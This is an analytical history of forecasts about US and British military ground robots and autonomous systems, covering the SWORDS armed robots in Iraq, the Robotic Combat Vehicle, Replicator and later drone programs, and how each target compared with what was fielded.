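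The comparison was a weak basis for judging the technology. The experts had seen the systems demonstrated before, but they ran no field trials for the study and did not use existing test data. The commercial vehicles had driven almost entirely on paved roads, while General Dynamics had designed its system for open country and demonstrated it there. The experts noted this advantage but drew their conclusion from basic tasks that the other systems could also do.

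The team's five measures did not cover some of the Army's other demands. The Army had told General Dynamics to keep building to the specifications of Future Combat Systems even after it cancelled the program, so the system had to drive backward as fast as forward, hide its sensors from the enemy and survive shock and electromagnetic interference. These demands raised the price. Even so, the expected production cost of about $250,000 per vehicle was lower than the estimates of more than $300,000 for each of the two Marine Corps vehicles, though higher than the figure of about $150,000 for Google's car.

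### Technology or demand?

The immediate reason for the cancellation was lack of demand. After Future Combat Systems ended, the Pentagon never validated a requirement for a self-driving ground vehicle, though officials tried several times. According to GAO, the Army cancelled the Multi-Mission vehicle at least partly because its users' priorities kept changing. The cancellation freed about $2.5 billion in planned funding for fiscal years 2013 to 2017. A finished navigation system would have had no vehicle to go on, and when General Dynamics offered in 2012 to finish the work already under way for $35 million, the Army turned it down. That was little more than one percent of the money the cancellation freed, so the price can hardly have been the obstacle.

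Commanders in the field urgently requested robots to deal with roadside bombs, and the Pentagon had a fast process for such requests. Officials ranked these requests too low to pursue, partly because the sensors for finding bombs were not mature. Immature technology therefore reduced demand, but the problem was the bomb sensors rather than the driving software.

The 2002 committee thought the Army's training and doctrine command, which represents future users, had good reason to be skeptical about ground robots. Users would not ask for a machine until they had seen it work, but developers needed those requests to know what to build. The committee proposed building a few prototypes, letting soldiers try them, and then writing the requirements. The Army instead wrote demanding specifications first and kept them after the reason for them no longer applied.

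Weak demand probably ended the program, but demand was weak in large part because the technology was unfinished. Kelly's cost estimate looks much too low. The Army expected to spend $50 million on developing the navigation system in fiscal year 2012 alone, as much as he had proposed spending over five years, and the hardest parts were still to be done. But his proposal covered only a small team working on perception, not the armor, networks and reverse gear.

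### Desert races and supply convoys

While General Dynamics worked on its system, DARPA offered prizes to anyone who could build a driverless vehicle. In the first race, held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, no vehicle finished the course of about 140 miles, and the best covered about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours, an average of about 31 km/h.

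This was remarkable progress for 19 months, but the task was easier than the Army's. Shortly before the start, the organizers gave each team a file of closely spaced GPS points, and most of the route followed dirt roads and desert tracks. The vehicles had to follow a known path and avoid rocks, but they faced no enemy and did not have to find their own way across open country. In 2007 DARPA moved the competition to streets on a closed air base in California, where six vehicles finished a course among moving traffic. Google then hired several leading engineers from these races to build its car, and much of the talent the races had attracted went on to develop vehicles for paved roads, where the customers were.

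Supply convoys looked like the easiest military use for driverless vehicles. Trucks mostly keep to roads, the crew of a lead truck can make the difficult decisions, and roadside bombs gave the Army a strong reason to take the drivers out of the other trucks. The Army's vehicle laboratory was already working on convoy following when the Red Team made its comparison. In 2014 the Army and Lockheed Martin ran a driverless convoy at Fort Hood, and in 2018 the Army hired Robotic Research to equip supply trucks so that several driverless ones could follow one with a driver. Soldiers tried out dozens of these trucks. The Army did not extend the system to the rest of its fleet, and by the mid-2020s it was looking at commercial self-driving kits instead.

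For off-road use, the Army mostly bought remote-controlled vehicles. In 2019 it ordered more than 600 small load carriers for infantry squads. These do much of the Donkey's job, but soldiers mainly steer them with a handheld controller. At about the same time, DARPA opened a new program on fast off-road driving, which suggests that its managers still considered the problem unsolved. In 2025 the Army was paying companies to put self-driving software on light infantry trucks for soldiers to try.

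### How the 2002 dates held up

The committee's date for the Searcher was about right. It was forecasting something that nearly existed. The National Academies' *Review of Current UGV Efforts* reports that the Army already had small remotely driven robots for clearing caves. Demand was slower to broaden. Keller wrote in May 2009, in *The time has come for military ground robots*, that until very recently the military had used ground robots mainly for bomb disposal, a narrower job than the committee had imagined.

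Judged generously, the 2009 date for the Donkey was a few years too early. By 2011 the Army's system could follow a vehicle at moderate speed, and the Red Team credited two other prototypes with following a soldier. By 2012 the Army had finished testing a robotic load carrier in Afghanistan. It is doubtful that any of these met the committee's own strict standard, which included operating at night, in bad weather, on unmapped ground and under enemy interference. The task force's forecast of a follower in Future Combat Systems by 2009 failed outright, because the program was cancelled that year.

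The Wingman was forecast for 2015, but the Army had nothing like it that year. The nearest later equivalent, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, was still a prototype in the 2020s. The Hunter-Killer did not arrive in 2025 either. No army has publicly shown a team of ground robots that can cross 150 km of unfamiliar country, choose an ambush site and hold it for days.

The committee's dates were conditional, and the Army did not meet the conditions. It did not fill every gap on time, and it never settled what it wanted. But the committee had little reason to expect that the conditions would hold, because it knew in 2002 that the Army had no requirement for the vehicles and no coherent plan, and that the user was skeptical. A realistic forecast would have added years to every date, and more years for the more autonomous vehicles.

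Its negative forecasts were much more accurate. The first version of Future Combat Systems would have had no highly autonomous vehicles even if the Army had kept to its schedule, because the navigation software was not ready in 2010. The follower technology was not ready by 2006. The warning about staffing has also been right so far, since the robots the Army bought in quantity still need someone to control them.

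## Armed robots in Iraq and the forecasts of 2003 to 2005

In 2002 the National Research Council committee advised the Army not to aim for total autonomy. A year later, a US Joint Forces Command team called Project Alpha recommended something close to it. The team's job was to find new ideas and pass them quickly to decision makers. Its study, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop", suggested that autonomous, networked robots might be "the norm rather than the exception by 2025", according to *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article from AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists.

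Gordon Johnson, who led the study, said in U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003) that the machines would operate largely autonomously, with limited human supervision. His definition of a robot was broad enough to include a truck that delivered supplies by itself, but he also expected robots that shoot. In one of his examples, a robot in a city hears a gunshot, locates the source to within a meter, and fires back in a fraction of a second. Nobody could approve a shot that quickly, so a commander would have to delegate the decision in advance.

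Johnson added that armies should use the machines only if they were at least as good as people, kept soldiers out of danger and saved money. Those conditions and the word "may" make the forecast hard to call strictly false, but it was a poor guide to 2025, mostly because of the word "autonomous". By then uncrewed machines were common in the war in Ukraine, but people were still steering most of them. The obstacles Johnson listed for AFCEA included batteries, jamming and enemies with robots of their own, but not perception, which the 2002 committee had considered the central problem.

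According to Kurzweil Library's *Robots for No Man's Land* (2004), a summary of a Washington Post report, the military planned to have robotic versions of the Stryker, a wheeled armored vehicle, in use by 2010. The Army's Strykers still had drivers that year. Robert Finkelstein, a University of Maryland professor, told the Post that battlefields would have no people on them well before the end of the century. That forecast can't be checked for decades.

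The most accurate forecast of the period was more cautious than the others. In January 2005 Jim Lowrie, whose company developed robotics for the military, told the Los Angeles Times that for the foreseeable future a person would decide who was friend or foe, because that was hard for a machine to do. The article, *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, was about a robot that left the decision entirely to a person. The Army planned to send 18 of these robots to Iraq in March or April.

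### How SWORDS worked

The robot was SWORDS, a machine gun on a small tracked vehicle. The Army expanded the acronym in several ways, most beginning "Special Weapons Observation". Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company, already made the vehicle, called Talon, for bomb disposal. Soldiers who used Talons asked for an armed version, and engineers from the company and the Army's Picatinny Arsenal built it in about six months for about $2 million.

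SWORDS stood about three feet high and moved at up to 4 mph. It carried a standard infantry gun with 300 to 350 rounds. The operator could be half a mile away, using a 30-pound control unit with two joysticks and a video screen. He drove the robot, looked for targets through its cameras and pressed a button to fire. The robot had no software for choosing targets, so the Army delegated no targeting decisions to it.

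The Army did not send any armed robots to Iraq in 2005. The best account of the delay is Ben Crispin's 2008 essay in Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine. The essay misdates Congress's goal for ground vehicles, but it collects most of the reporting of the time. It cites Noah Schachtman of Wired, who reported that radio problems sometimes made early versions of the robot ignore a command or obey it up to eight seconds late. One of the robot's guns fired 750 rounds a minute, according to the Los Angeles Times, so it could have fired another 100 rounds if an order to cease fire had arrived eight seconds late.

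Engineers changed the software so that the robot would ignore delayed commands, and added a switch to shut it down. The robot passed an Army safety review in 2006. The software change made it safer but probably less useful in a city, where concrete walls weaken radio signals. American convoys carried jammers to stop insurgents from setting off bombs by radio, and the jammers could interfere with the Army's own robots.

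### Three robots behind sandbags

In the summer of 2007 the Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. It had planned to send 18 about two years earlier. The three went to the 3rd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division, according to StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007). Newser, summarizing a Wired report, said they were on reconnaissance and street patrols. Their program manager said they had not fired yet, but "that'll be happening soon."

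The armed robots apparently never fired at the enemy. A 2008 Wired post, *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, quotes a Popular Mechanics report that they had not fired a single shot, and none of the later accounts mentions one. Magnuson reported in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* that senior Army leaders had been uncomfortable about sending the robots on combat missions and that the robots were sitting in fixed positions behind sandbags. Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, asked him, "why not just put it on a tripod".

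Quinn's complaint was reasonable, but guard duty was close to the official plan. StrategyPage, a military news site that is not always reliable, reported that the Army had announced SWORDS as an armed sentry and that the brigade commander had asked for twenty more. If so, he may have liked having a machine gun at a guard post without needing a soldier behind it.

Quinn also described a circular problem. The Army had not worked out tactics for armed ground robots, and it could not do so until it had enough of them to train with. Johnson had complained of a similar "can't do" loop in 2003, which resembled the standoff the 2002 committee had found between users and developers. Johnson and his colleagues had thought a demonstration might convince the skeptics, but the skeptics were still unconvinced after the Army had a working machine in a war zone.

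### The reports that the gun moved

At a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems, what had happened to SWORDS. He said the gun had started moving when it was not intended to move. Popular Mechanics reported this along with a claim that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) presented the malfunction as an attempt by the robots to aim at their own side.

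Within days Foster-Miller called the story an "urban legend", and Popular Mechanics published a correction. Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports the company's account that the robots had moved without a command three times, all before the Army certified them as safe. The causes were a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a burnt-out motor that let a robot slide backward down a hill, and the company had fixed the wiring and soldering faults. Fahey himself confirmed by email that SWORDS was still in Iraq.

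The company had an obvious interest in this account, and part of its denial was implausible. According to Crispin, it claimed that the military had never planned to buy more than three robots, although the Army had publicly announced 18. Magnuson also reported Fahey's explanation that the Army had rushed to meet an urgent request and developed the robot without thorough engineering. Fahey said the gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it".

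Almost a decade later, Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* gave a slightly different account. Shortly before the robots left for Iraq, one moved by itself during a demonstration for senior officers, and the commander in the field then ordered that the robots be kept in place. In this account the vehicle moved, whereas Fahey had described the gun moving. The timing is also hard to reconcile with the company's claim that every fault occurred before the 2006 safety review. Crispin's description of the electronics shows how either the vehicle or the gun could move without a shot being fired. The gun mount required an encrypted, authenticated signal before it would fire, but the vehicle under it was much simpler.

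The best-supported account is that the robots malfunctioned before they reached Iraq, no gun fired without an order, and the Army kept the robots in Iraq but did not let them move. Years after the correction, Vice was still reporting the more dramatic version, in which the Army withdrew the robots after a few months because they aimed badly.

### The 80 that the Army never bought

The Army also approved 80 more SWORDS under an urgent procedure. *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (Ward, 2007) quotes an Army spokesman who blamed the delay on "limited funding" in fiscal years 2006 and 2007. SWORDS was not a program of record, meaning it had no regular place in the Army's budget. In 2008 the responsible office still had not asked for the money, and the robots were never built.

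At $200,000 to $230,000 each, 80 robots would have cost $16 million to $18 million. According to Route Fifty's *Robots pressed into defense duties* (2004), the Pentagon spent $18 million in 2004 on five models of unarmed robot, several of them for removing bombs. The Army could therefore have found the money for SWORDS if senior officials had made it a high enough priority.

### The unarmed robots

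The Pentagon badly wanted bomb-disposal robots. Before 2004, according to AFCEA, the joint robotics office supported only a small number of machines, used against bombs and mines in Bosnia and Kosovo. The Pentagon then asked for 162 robots for Iraq and Afghanistan in an initially classified request. No single company could make that many, so five shared the work. The totals below for all ground robots come from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *NDIA Briefing* (2007), a set of slides for a defense industry audience.

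| Year | Ground robots, Iraq and Afghanistan | Armed SWORDS in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 22 (Afghanistan only) | 0 |
| 2004 | 162 | 0 |
| 2005 | 1,800 | 0 (18 planned) |
| 2006 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 2007 | 5,000 | 3 |

Other counts differ. The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* reports that the Army had 2,400 robots at the end of 2005, and StrategyPage (2008) puts the peak in Iraq alone at nearly 2,000, in 2007. The office may have counted robots in training or repair. By any of these counts, the number grew at least tenfold within about three years, faster than almost any forecaster of military robots had suggested. The Vindicator called the machines "combat robots", so a casual reader in 2006 might have thought that Johnson's forecast of a robot army was coming true early.

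These robots were not very reliable. StrategyPage (2005) described lost radio links and machines that rebooted at bad moments, the same sort of problem that delayed SWORDS. According to the robotics office, the robots went on 30,000 missions in Iraq in 2006, and soldiers used them to find and clear 11,100 bombs. That year 150 robots were destroyed, or one for every 200 missions. Technicians made about 16,000 repairs a year, roughly one for every two missions. StrategyPage's 2008 report attributes only 20 percent of the damage to combat and the rest to operators' mistakes.

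Soldiers put up with this because without a robot, a person in a heavy protective suit had to walk up to a suspected bomb. When a robot broke down beside one, its team lost time and perhaps an expensive machine. Roadside bombs were the enemy's most effective weapon in both wars, according to the 2008 report of JIEDDO, the Pentagon office set up to counter them. By 2006 standard procedure was to send a robot first and use the suit only where the ground was too rough for the robot. A Marine colonel in the robotics office told The Vindicator that three years earlier he had to beg people to try a robot.

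The robots' job was also simple, and bomb-disposal teams already did it. The teams knew what they needed to look at, had time to do it slowly, and could use a robot without new tactics or a new kind of unit. The robots were unarmed, so nobody had to decide who was allowed to fire. They were cheap next to a crewed vehicle, but prices ranged from $50,000 to $200,000 or more, and the most expensive cost about as much as SWORDS. Price therefore explains less of the difference than the job does.

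### What the officers did not trust

The officers doubted whether SWORDS would keep its loaded gun still when nobody had told it to move. This concern was more basic than the question people often focus on, whether a machine can choose its targets well. A soldier chose the targets and fired the gun, but even a responsible operator could not remove that doubt. Keeping a human in control of the trigger, which is at the center of most proposed rules on autonomous weapons, was not enough to get SWORDS used.

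Mistrust is only part of the explanation. Crispin points out that accidents killed 30 people during testing of the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft, and the program went on. An early Predator drone malfunctioned over the Balkans and nearly crashed into a primary school, and the military kept buying Predators. Both aircraft had strong backers and could do things nothing else in the inventory could. SWORDS had no budget line and few users, and an ordinary machine gun on a tripod could do most of what the Army let SWORDS do. I think this lack of a clear use mattered most, because the Talons malfunctioned constantly and soldiers kept asking for more.

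Armed Predators were remotely controlled, like SWORDS, but commanders used them often. A drone flies well away from friendly troops and usually has a clear radio path or a satellite link. SWORDS would have driven among American infantry on streets full of jammers, where a gun that swung the wrong way would have pointed at them.

Fahey warned that one bad accident might keep the Army from fielding an armed robot for 10 to 20 years. No such accident happened, and MAARS, Foster-Miller's larger successor to SWORDS, performed as intended in front of big crowds at Fort Benning, Georgia, in 2010. But nearly a decade after SWORDS reached Iraq, Magnuson still found no armed ground robots in the US inventory and no Army or Marine Corps program to buy any.

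Officials in these years also made forecasts that were too cautious. In Defense Media Network's *Unmanned Ground Vehicles (UGVs)*, Colonel Jim Braden, who ran the joint robotics office, said he expected armed robots eventually, always with a human deciding what they did. He saw no military application for AI that learns and makes its own decisions. Armies now spend heavily on such software, so this forecast looks about as wrong as the Project Alpha date.

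Later experiments suggest that soldiers take longer to become familiar with armed robots than the planners of 2003 assumed. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes soldiers who operated armed robotic vehicles as a crew. Even after substantial training, they reported low to moderate trust and did many tasks by hand. The researchers thought this might be because the technology was at an early stage and completely new to its users, which was also true of SWORDS in 2007.

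## The Robotic Combat Vehicle, Replicator and other Western targets since 2014

The US Army came out of Iraq and Afghanistan with thousands of bomb-disposal robots but no armed ground robots in its regular inventory, and it was under orders to shrink. In January 2014 General Robert Cone, who ran the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, told an aviation symposium that the Army was considering cutting a brigade combat team, its basic fighting unit, from about 4,000 soldiers to about 3,000 and using robots and drones to make up for some of the lost soldiers.

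Cone was describing a study. Madrigal (2014), in *The Future of the Army*, quotes him as having "clear guidance to think about" robots taking over some of a brigade's tasks. According to *Shrinking Army Studies Buying Robots to Replace Soldiers* (2014), a post on Military.com, he said the Army "may" make the cut "in coming years". Popular Science's *Robots May Replace One-Fourth Of U.S. Combat Soldiers By 2030, Says General* gives a year in its headline, but its first sentence refers to the middle of the century. The headline writer may have added the 2030 date. Without it, Cone's remark has no deadline, so nobody can score it.

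### Carter and Milley

General Sir Nick Carter, the head of Britain's armed forces, suggested the same fraction on Sky News in November 2020, when he guessed that a future British army might number 120,000, of which 30,000 "might be robots, who knows?" The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* reports that he meant forces designed for the 2030s, and that the robots could be autonomous or remotely controlled. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* left "who knows?" out of the quotation, which made his speculation look like an estimate.

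It is not clear whether Carter's robots would have replaced anyone. His figures leave 90,000 people. Britain then had roughly 80,000 regular soldiers and 30,000 reservists, so the robots would have replaced about 20,000 people if he was counting reservists, and nobody if he was counting only regulars. In the same interviews he complained about uncertainty over the defense budget, which gave him a reason to describe an attractive future force. A few months later, before the robots had arrived, the government announced that it would cut the regular army to 72,500.

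The head of the British Army, General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, had set an earlier target the week before. According to The Defense Post, he wanted teams of humans and machines to be commonplace by 2025, with an armored vehicle acting as a "mothership" that commanded several robots. The British Army missed this goal and was still trying out ground robots in small numbers in 2025.

General Mark Milley's prediction is the most ambitious of the group and the closest to a real forecast. He had retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the top US military post, so he had no budget to defend. At an Axios event on July 11, 2024, he said that in 10 to 15 years "my guess is a third, maybe 25% to a third" of the US military would be robotic (Army Times, 2024). Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts* (2024) adds that he expected other countries to design their forces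 similarly. He also said that AI systems could command and control the robots, which goes beyond robotization to delegation, but he gave no number or date for that.

Milley's forecast window runs from 2034 to 2039, so it is still open. As with Warner's one-third, whether the forecast comes true will depend on what counts as a robot. If the share is machines as a fraction of machines and people together, and active-duty personnel stay near 1.3 million, then 25 percent requires about 430,000 robots and one-third requires 650,000. The Pentagon already wants more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, and at that rate it could reach Milley's range by the mid-2030s without replacing any tank crews. Most of those drones explode on their first mission, however, which makes them similar to artillery shells, and shells have never been counted as a share of the Army.

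### The dated milestones of 2017

In March 2017 the Army published a 30-page strategy for robotic and autonomous systems that was more detailed than anything a general had offered. It divided its aims into three periods, 2017 to 2020, 2021 to 2030, and 2031 to 2040. The U.S. Army's *RAS Strategy*, a draft from October 2016, labels the aims for these periods "realistic", "feasible" and "visionary". These labels roughly indicate confidence, which almost none of the earlier forecasters had stated. The draft also acknowledges that even the near-term aims were only partially funded.

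IDGA's *The Army's Priorities for Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)*, a conference organizer's reprint, lists the Army's aims for 2017 to 2020: give foot soldiers a better view of their surroundings, lighten their loads, automate ground resupply, clear routes more effectively and improve bomb-disposal robots. The list includes no unmanned combat vehicles. The far-term aims in C4ISRNET (2017) include persistent reconnaissance by swarms.

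The Army did reasonably well on the simpler items. It began giving infantry squads pocket-sized surveillance drones in 2019, ordered its load carriers the same year, and was replacing its old bomb-disposal robots by 2020. But the driverless convoy trucks for automated resupply, the aim that depended most on a vehicle driving itself, never got beyond trials with soldiers.

A caption in Army News Service's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* predicted that by 2025 soldiers would patrol cities on foot with robots carrying their rucksacks. Some infantry units did have such robots by then, but soldiers mostly steered them by hand, and the Army had bought enough for only part of its infantry.

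### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army's main attempt to build a combat robot after Future Combat Systems was the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV). Planners envisioned it scouting for ambushes and escorting tank formations on their flanks. Operators would control it from a nearby crewed vehicle, and the Army hoped that better software would eventually let one person control several RCVs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes the three versions in the Army's January 2019 plan.

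| Version | Weight | How it would travel | Main weapons | Attitude to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | up to 10 tons | by helicopter | anti-tank missiles or a recoilless gun | expendable |
| Medium | 10–20 tons | one per C-130 transport aircraft | able to defeat light and medium armor | "durable", more survivable than the light version |
| Heavy | 20–30 tons | two per C-17 transport aircraft | able to defeat any known armored vehicle | as survivable as a crewed vehicle |

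The heavy version gave up much of the weight saving that had attracted the Army to robots in 2000, because a robot that must survive as well as a tank needs some kind of protection. The Army never built this version.

In January 2020 the Army chose QinetiQ North America to build four light prototypes and Textron to build four medium ones. That summer, soldiers in Colorado tried the concept with old M113 troop carriers converted to remote control. A driver and a gunner operated each robot from the back of a modified Bradley infantry vehicle. A Bradley has a crew of three, so the robot moved people out of danger but reduced the crew by only one. A medium prototype fired its gun in live tests at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in June 2021, according to Janes' *US Army 'defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development*.

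The Army kept scaling back the plan. In August 2023 its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, postponed the medium version and called the light one "a necessary first step" toward larger robots. By March 2024 the Army had merged the versions into a single vehicle with a common chassis. Four companies were to deliver prototypes late that summer. The Army planned to pick one of them around March 2025, decide on production in fiscal year 2027 and equip the first unit in fiscal year 2028.

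The software was well behind this schedule. After the Army tested off-road driving software in June 2024, one official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". The National Research Council committee had identified the same obstacle 22 years earlier. Companies complained that the Army had separate, poorly coordinated plans for the robot's chassis, weapons and radios, and that it was too attached to its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Army officials conceded that the software was not good enough yet and that early robots would suit only limited missions, but argued that soldiers had to use the vehicles before anyone could fix them.

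Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025) reported in early March 2025 that the Army had chosen Textron. Two months later the Army halted the program. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the Army's ground combat programs, wrote to his staff on May 1 that "RCV will stop development".

### Why the Army stopped

An unnamed Army source explained the cancellation in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*, saying the Army still needed robotic combat vehicles but did not want to pick one company "and pay almost $3 million per copy". The Army itself had designed the competition to end with one company. The price was also too high for an expendable robot, because a commander who can replace a $3 million vehicle only after a long wait will probably protect it almost as carefully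 as a crewed one.

Breaking Defense also reported that, around the time the companies learned Textron had won, Army leaders were looking for programs to cut and put the RCV on the list. The Pentagon had told the services to move 8 percent of their budgets to higher priorities. The complaint about price may be sincere, but no one made it publicly until after the search for savings had begun.

Other explanations are plausible but rest on weaker evidence. A robot that needs two operators and a constant radio signal is a poor bargain at $3 million, but Breaking Defense's sources did not mention either requirement. Small attack drones had also become a serious threat to armored vehicles in Ukraine, which probably affected the Army's view of a robot that size, but the sources did not mention cheap drones either. General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, came closest when he said in March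 that technology had changed so much in a couple of years that the Army "probably wouldn't buy the same things", but he was talking about Army equipment in general.

Accounts also differ on whether the Army cancelled the RCV. The Congressional Research Service thought the Army was moving "in a different and less costly direction". Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, treated the decision as a cancellation and called it "terribly unfair and a real mistake", according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army’s Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. Collins had a local interest because she represents Maine, home of the Textron subsidiary that developed the Ripsaw.

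By August 2025 the Army had a replacement effort for commercially based robotic vehicles costing at most $650,000 each, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. That is less than a quarter of the RCV's price. No unit had received a production vehicle from the RCV program, so it is fair to treat the program as cancelled when judging the 2019 plan.

### Replicator's promise

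On August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator and promised that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in multiple domains, such as air, land and sea. The deadline was unusually short, at 18 to 24 months. She called the systems attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. They were meant to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. A swarm of them would also be hard to target, and China might have to spend an expensive missile on each one.

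The promise avoided several weaknesses of the earlier targets. It had a number, though a vague one, and a date too near for officials to leave all the work to their successors. It also relied on machines that companies could already make. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists several that the Pentagon confirmed, among them the Switchblade 600, a small missile that can circle while its operator looks for a target. Most of these machines did not have to drive off-road, a problem that had held back ground robots for decades.

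Replicator struggled to buy and produce the machines quickly. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, describes several "valleys of death" where promising technology gets stuck, above all between a working prototype and production in quantity. Before Replicator, the Pentagon had run a program of experiments meant to speed up this step. Of its first 23 projects, which senior officials followed closely, nine (39 percent) were mature enough to pass to the armed services for further development and production.

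Hicks and Sherman compare Replicator with the Pentagon's rush to buy mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed tens of thousands of these trucks into service, and casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 percent lower than in Humvees. But the Marine Corps officer who managed the purchase thought most programs could not match its consistent support from senior leaders and "almost unlimited budget". Replicator had no war driving it and far less money. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programs in the fiscal year 2023 budget and received $200 million for 2024. If that $500 million had to pay for 3,000 systems, each could cost about $167,000, including any software and testing.

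Bill Greenwalt, a defense analyst, predicted the outcome within two months of Replicator's announcement. He told a House committee in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting the program's timeline, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules.

### Hundreds, or thousands on contract

Officials kept saying that Replicator was on schedule. In December 2024, eight months before the deadline, Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the program, said "we're in good shape" to provide thousands of systems on time (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Replicator ‘on Track’ to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*). In June 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that it had "made enormous strides" toward delivering multiple thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft.

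T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase until early summer 2025, then gave the most specific public account of what had arrived. At a Brookings Institution event, he said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still being produced. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that Allen considered the goal on track when he left. Both that headline and the later verdict of failure rest partly on his figures.

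The dispute is largely about whether the goal was to procure the drones or to field them. Maher's article describes the goal as procuring thousands of drones, and procurement includes signing contracts. Hicks had promised to field them, which in ordinary military use means that troops have them. By that standard Replicator missed by a wide margin, because the Pentagon had delivered less than half of the drones even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000 and "hundreds" meant 999.

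The evidence for this verdict is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. The Congressional Research Service attributes the claim that only hundreds had arrived to one former defense official, and links it to the Brookings event where Allen spoke. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) says that several current and former officials had suggested a similar number, but the Pentagon would not confirm it. Allen's figure also covers only the period up to his departure, so more drones could have arrived between then and the end of August. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified. Members of Congress had also had trouble getting details about the program.

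There is an obvious military reason to keep the types of drones and their locations secret. It is less clear how knowing the total would help China, since Hicks had announced the approximate total in advance to deter China. If the Pentagon had reached several thousand drones by August 2025, someone would probably have disclosed it.

Supporters also argue that the number was never the main point. Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator "was never just about buying drones" and that its larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys things. They note that in December 2025 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific answered a question about its status by quoting *Young Frankenstein*: "It's alive." Officials may well have learned from the program to move faster, and the later drone programs are some evidence for that. But nobody announced this change as a target with a date, so it does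 not count toward meeting the forecast.

Most of Replicator's systems also needed people to operate them. The Pentagon hired seven companies for Replicator's software, and officials said the second set of purchases would focus on helping machines work together. The Congressional Research Service expected swarming to require further advances in AI or communications. It also asked how many people it would take to operate thousands of uncrewed systems, a question that had also worried the 2002 committee.

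### The offices that took over

Replicator was largely divided between two new organizations rather than ended. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had added a second phase, Replicator 2, in September 2024 for weapons against small drones. In August 2025, as the deadline for the first phase passed, Hegseth moved the second phase's resources to Joint Interagency Task Force 401. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026, more than 15 months after Austin's announcement. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over much of the rest of Replicator.

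In July 2026 the Pentagon put both organizations and the Defense Innovation Unit under a single office for unmanned systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that this office had sent more than 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East by early November, using about $782 million. More than 24,000 were for defense against drones. The rest included just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, so only about one system in 18 was a drone or an uncrewed vessel. Someone who remembers the headline figure could easily conclude that Replicator had exceeded its target many times over.

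On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would run autonomous and robotic forces across the services and have some of the powers of a service itself (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). That headline was premature. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* reports that the command does not exist yet, that its target date is October 1, 2027, and that Congress still has to pass the law that would create it. A Senate committee has approved the idea, but the House has not. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so different people will be running the committees when the command is due to start.

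### Small drones: 200,000 by 2027

The Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap attack drones through a series of competitions called Gauntlets, has the largest current American target. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports a target of more than 200,000 drones by 2027. The first Gauntlet, early in 2026, led to orders for about 30,000. After the second, in late summer, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more.

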